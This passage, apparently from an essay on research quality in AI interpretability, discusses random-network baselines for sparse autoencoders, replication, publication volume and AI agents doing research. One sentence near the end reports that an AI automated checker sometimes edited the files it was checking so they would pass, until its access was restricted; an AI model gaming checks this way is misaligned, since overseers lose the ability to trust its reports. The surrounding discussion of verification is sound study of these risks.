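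They used Pythia, a family of public language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random numbers in place of all its parameters, matched to the average and spread of the originals
- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model
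- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word looked different each time

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs at several layers of each version, mostly on 100 million tokens of ordinary text. Each SAE had 64 times as many directions as the activations had dimensions, and used 32 of them at a time. They drew 100 directions at random from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter language model describe what each one responded to. They then gave the model texts with certain tokens marked, and it had to judge, from the description alone, whether those were the tokens the direction responded to. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

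The trained and random versions of the largest model had overlapping scores, while the control was close to chance. The SAEs also rebuilt the activations of trained and random models about equally well. So a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

A random network still gives each word a consistent input vector, and its random arithmetic may preserve much of that pattern. An SAE can then find a direction for a particular word. A description of that direction will be easy to write and will predict its activity well, even though the network has learned nothing about the word's meaning.

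Heap and colleagues found a difference between the SAEs for trained and random models that the standard scores missed. They measured how many different tokens each direction responded to. In trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In random models, directions in later layers still mostly responded to only one or a few tokens.

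The result covers only one family of models, one collection of text and one model for writing the descriptions. The random versions scored relatively poorly in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. In earlier work on chess, other researchers found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that these average scores can't establish that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

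Some researchers had used baselines. In 2023 Bricken's team at Anthropic compared a trained one-layer model with one that had random weights, and their scores differed clearly. This fits the results for small models but was weak evidence about large ones. Cunningham's team compared SAE directions with random directions inside a trained model. This shows that SAEs find better directions than random selection does, but not that training created the structure they find.

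Without the right baseline, weak claims can pile up even if every team reports its numbers honestly. Suppose SAEs score 0.80 on a trained model and 0.75 on one with random weights. A reader who compares 0.80 with chance, 0.50, sees an improvement of 0.30, but only 0.05 of it depends on training. If another team raises the score to 0.83, the gain may come entirely from better descriptions of single words. A third team might then adopt the new SAE for its higher score. Each comparison is correct, but together they suggest progress in understanding models that may not have happened.

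The missing check would have been quick on small models, where training an SAE could take less than an hour. On large models it roughly doubles the work, since it requires training a second set of SAEs.

### Whether newcomers were the main source

Professionals used these scores as much as newcomers did, so it would be unfair to blame newcomers for the weak claims. Other well-known professional work has had similar problems. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined published explanations of how parts of language models do particular tasks. One paper had described a component as attending to the previous token. In 150 samples of general text, the component attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The description could still hold for the prompts in the original study, but experiments on that task didn't consistently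 show the pattern either.

Bai and colleagues also found problems in code that accompanied published papers. One set of files lacked the code for two of the paper's experiments, and another included a notebook that would not open. More than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check. That figure overstates the problem, because two thirds of the projects were by AI agents, the checklist was strict, and a project failed an item if any of three automated runs found a fault. Some faults were minor coding errors that the agents had fixed later in the same project.

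Newcomers probably make more mistakes per report, because they have less practice and time. But a mistake does more harm when more people rely on it. Suppose 250 newcomer reports are wrong 75% of the time, and each wrong one leads to an average of 0.05 wasted projects. That adds up to about nine wasted projects. If 50 prominent papers are wrong 25% of the time, but each wrong one leads to five wasted projects, the total is about 63. These numbers are invented, but they show why a high error rate wouldn't by itself make newcomers the main source of harm.

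Newcomers have also corrected professionals, for instance in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, the MATS project that tested published explanations. On the available evidence, the most harmful weak results in interpretability came from methods and measures that the whole field trusted. Newcomers and the best-funded laboratories both produced such results by using them.

Some critics fear that too many naive or deferential newcomers will lower the standard of debate, which worries them more than individual errors do. MATS replied that its scholars should follow the principle "download but don't defer" when they learn their mentors' views. It added that each scholar must write a research plan a month into the main programme, explaining what danger the project addresses and how the work would reduce it. These are sensible ways to discourage uncritical agreement, but they do little to show whether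 a finished result is true.

### Ignoring bad work and missing good work

If researchers can ignore bad work, most of the noise term disappears. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni made this case in 2023 on his blog Experimental History, using a distinction between weak-link and strong-link problems. Food safety is a weak-link problem because one poisonous product can kill people, however good the rest are. Music is a strong-link problem because people listen to what they like, and the bad songs hardly matter. He thinks science is also a strong-link problem, because in the long run better theories survive and worse ones disappear.

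On this view, strict screening does more harm than good because it keeps out not only some bad work but also strange ideas that might become breakthroughs. Mastroianni estimates that reviewers collectively spend about 15,000 years of work a year trying to stop bad research from being published. He also sees little point in large replication projects, because he thinks most studies don't matter whether or not they replicate. This is close to the hits-based argument, and it suggests that *Z* is small.

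But he concedes that worse ideas can use up resources and mislead people for a while, sometimes longer than a lifetime. That matters a lot to anyone who wants interpretability to help before AI becomes much more powerful. A reader of the post added that some problems depend on the average quality of the work. This reader used research papers at work and needed the ordinary ones to be reliable, as doctors do when they choose between common drugs.

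The comparison with music also leaves out how people judge quality. A listener can tell within a minute whether a song is worth hearing, and that judgement can't really be wrong. Somebody who reads that an SAE direction represents deception can't tell from the description whether it does. If checking takes hours, people can ignore bad work only after spending that time or by relying on the author's reputation, which will hurt unknown newcomers with good results most.

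*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) offers evidence for the opposite view. Chu and Evans suggest two ways a large volume of papers could hide new ideas. Overloaded readers and reviewers may make sense of each paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors have less reason to write anything that doesn't fit. New ideas may also arrive too quickly for any of them to get enough attention to spread far.

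"Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science" covers about 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%, while the share received by the least cited half had fallen from 43.7% to a little over 20%.

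Chu and Evans also used a measure of disruption, which is high when later papers cite a new paper without citing the older work it built on. The last column below is their estimated share multiplied by the number of papers.

| Papers in the field that year | Correlation of the top-50 list with the next year's | Papers that disrupt more than they develop | Highly disruptive papers | Number of highly disruptive papers |
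|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | – | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

In these estimates, the total number of highly disruptive papers still rises as the field grows, but the last 90,000 papers add only 240 of them. This supports the earlier argument about diminishing returns more than it supports the idea that each extra paper does harm.

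Interpretability is probably near the top row of the table. By the earlier counts, newcomers produced between 105 and 260 recorded projects, which is tiny compared with the output of the fields in this data. If interpretability published 1,000 papers a year and newcomers added another 250, then based on the pattern in the table, the share of disruptive papers would fall from 49% to about 47%, but the number of disruptive papers would rise.

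The answer changes if the field is taken to be all of machine learning, where interpretability researchers also compete for attention. Bai and colleagues note that submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, grew from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. Machine learning is large enough for the effects Chu and Evans describe, but a few hundred newcomer reports would make almost no difference to its size.

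It is also unclear whether size itself causes the pattern. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, consider another explanation. A small, new field may explore many directions until it settles on some fruitful ideas, and then grow because those ideas attract more people. They found that size had an effect beyond that of the passage of time, but could not rule out this explanation.

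SAEs look somewhat like one of these stories. Within about a year of the 2023 papers, they were a standard topic and a large share of the field had moved to them. In the data, papers that became famous typically did so in less than a year in the largest fields, compared with nine years in fields with 1,000 papers. But interpretability researchers read the same few forums and know many of the same people, so ideas can spread quickly for reasons unrelated to overload. We also can't tell from citations alone whether a better idea went unnoticed.

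### What reduces the harm

The easiest way to reduce the harm is to label weak results honestly. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper. Google DeepMind has published short pieces on SAEs that it said "didn't meet our bar for a full paper". In one, a single SAE direction for anger steered a model better than the original anger vector, but an SAE version of a wedding vector was slightly worse than the original. Readers can learn from both results without treating either as settled.

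Labels only work if people remember them, and many readers of the 2022 interim report on SAEs did not. It might help to put the uncertainty in the claim itself, as in "this direction responds to angry text in 40 examples from one model", because people who repeat the claim are then more likely to repeat its limits.

Publishing null results corrects a different distortion, which arises when people report only their successes. Suppose 20 students independently test the same false idea, and each has a 5% chance of a positive result. The chance that at least one gets a positive result by luck is 64%. If the others don't publish, readers see one success and no failures. Reports of failure would also stop a twenty-first student from testing the idea again. But they add to what researchers have to read, so a line in a shared spreadsheet is often better than a full post. Bailey's sheet for Nanda's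 problem list could easily have had a column for failed attempts.

Independent replication can improve reliability a lot. Of the 240 positive findings from the loose analysis, 25% are true. If a second team retests all 240 on new data, using a careful method that detects 60% of true effects and passes 5% of false ones, 36 true and 9 false findings survive, so the share that are true rises to 80%. The retest also wrongly rejects 24 true findings, so people should look again before dropping a promising idea that failed to replicate. If the second team is as loose as the first, 36 false findings survive along with the 36 true ones, and the share that are true is only 50%.

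Replicating everything would take too long, so it makes sense to start with results that people are about to build on. That partly answers Mastroianni's objection, because there is no need to replicate studies that everyone ignores.

Review can help too, if reviewers do more than read the paper. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as three steps: breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. A beginner who only labels a "French neuron" has skipped the third step. When Bai and colleagues stopped their automated reviewer from running the code, its agreement with human experts fell from above 80% to about 45% on average. It also failed too many projects, so reviewers who read without testing can reject good work as well as accept bad work.

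### When AI agents run the projects

AI agents have already greatly reduced the human work needed for some projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers, with mostly logistical help from people. A human expert criticised one paper mainly for generalising too far from a few experiments. In its own final review, the agent admitted a similar weakness in a conclusion drawn from only six hand-designed statistics.

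Checking results can take more work than producing them, as an example from SAE research shows. In *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* (2026), a MATS participant describes leaving Claude to improve SAEs overnight on an artificial benchmark. Because the researchers had built the benchmark's 16,000 features, they could measure how accurately an SAE detected them, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 by morning. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from the participant, it reached 0.97, the level of a classifier trained with the right answers. One of Claude's ideas came from a 2010 paper the participant had never heard of.

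Each SAE took about 20 minutes to train on the benchmark, but checking one change properly on real language models could easily cost more than $1,000, because the results were noisy and different measures often disagreed. The idea from the 2010 paper seemed to break on real models at its original setting, and at gentler settings the participant couldn't tell whether it helped. Claude had also confidently rejected one idea after a bug kept its code from testing anything.

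In the comments, a co-author of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) warned that many supposed gains from automated research are probably noise, because AI can try far more ideas than people can. Trying more ideas makes the best result look better even if none of them work. Suppose every idea is useless and scores vary only by chance. The best of 10 ideas would typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

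Researchers can limit the risk of overstating a lucky result by choosing a probe on one set of data and reporting its error on another, as the Gemini paper did. It trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and chose the one that did best on the first set. On the second set, this choice reduced the error score by only 0.008 on average compared with a typical starting point. Changing the probe's design reduced the error much more, from 0.064 for a simple probe to 0.025 for the best. The starting point with the lowest error on the second set was often much better than the chosen one, so choosing and reporting on the same data would have overstated how well the probe worked.

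The MATS participant agreed that many such results were probably noise, but thought the work worthwhile even if only 10% of it gave real insight. This is the hits-based argument again, with each project costing almost nothing. The argument depends on how much it costs to find the good 10%. If each idea needs a $1,000 test, testing costs about $10,000 per good idea, even if the tests are never wrong.

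More capable agents may check their own work better, but recent ones still misread evidence. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts each and asked them to find the direction that best matched each concept among the 131,072 in an SAE. The agents could write test texts and see which directions responded. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for directions chosen by experts. The agents came close to the experts in telling a concept apart from similar ones, but their best average score for steering was 31.5, against the experts' 57.8.

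In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then chose a direction for Portuguese that had responded more strongly to the English sentence. On another task, the same model suspected that a direction for cats was really detecting the letters "cat". It tested the direction on "Copycat killer" and rejected it when the response was even stronger than for sentences about real cats. Agents that searched more didn't reliably do better, and Tan and colleagues attribute success more to choosing good counterexamples and reading results accurately.

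It is also hard to test an agent's research ability by asking it to reproduce known findings. Haklay's team built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, and compared its explanations with six published analyses. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts. But the model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the papers, and some of the published explanations were doubtful, so agreement could mean that the agent had reproduced a memorised mistake.

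AI can also speed up checking. Bai and colleagues' automated checker caught 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found, plus 51 that the experts missed. It usually took less than half an hour on projects by AI agents and about an hour on human-written code. But in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, and the team had to restrict its access.

Even faster checking may not keep up with the number of findings. Suppose agents make it possible to test 100,000 hypotheses instead of 1,000, with the same loose analysis as before. They would report 6,000 true findings and 18,000 false ones. Checking them all by hand, at 2.2 hours each, would take about 27 researcher-years, compared with a little over three months for the original 240 findings. Bai and colleagues' automated checker caught 77% of the problems that humans had identified. If a checker caught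 the same share of the false findings, about 4,100 would remain, which is 23 times as many as the original projects produced before any checking.

Agents don't have to publish everything they find, though. An organiser could withhold some data from the agents, test only the most promising results on it, and record how many ideas the agents tried. A newcomer could do much of this work, for example by rerunning a popular method on a random network. Such projects are still fairly cheap and become more useful as the number of untested claims grows.
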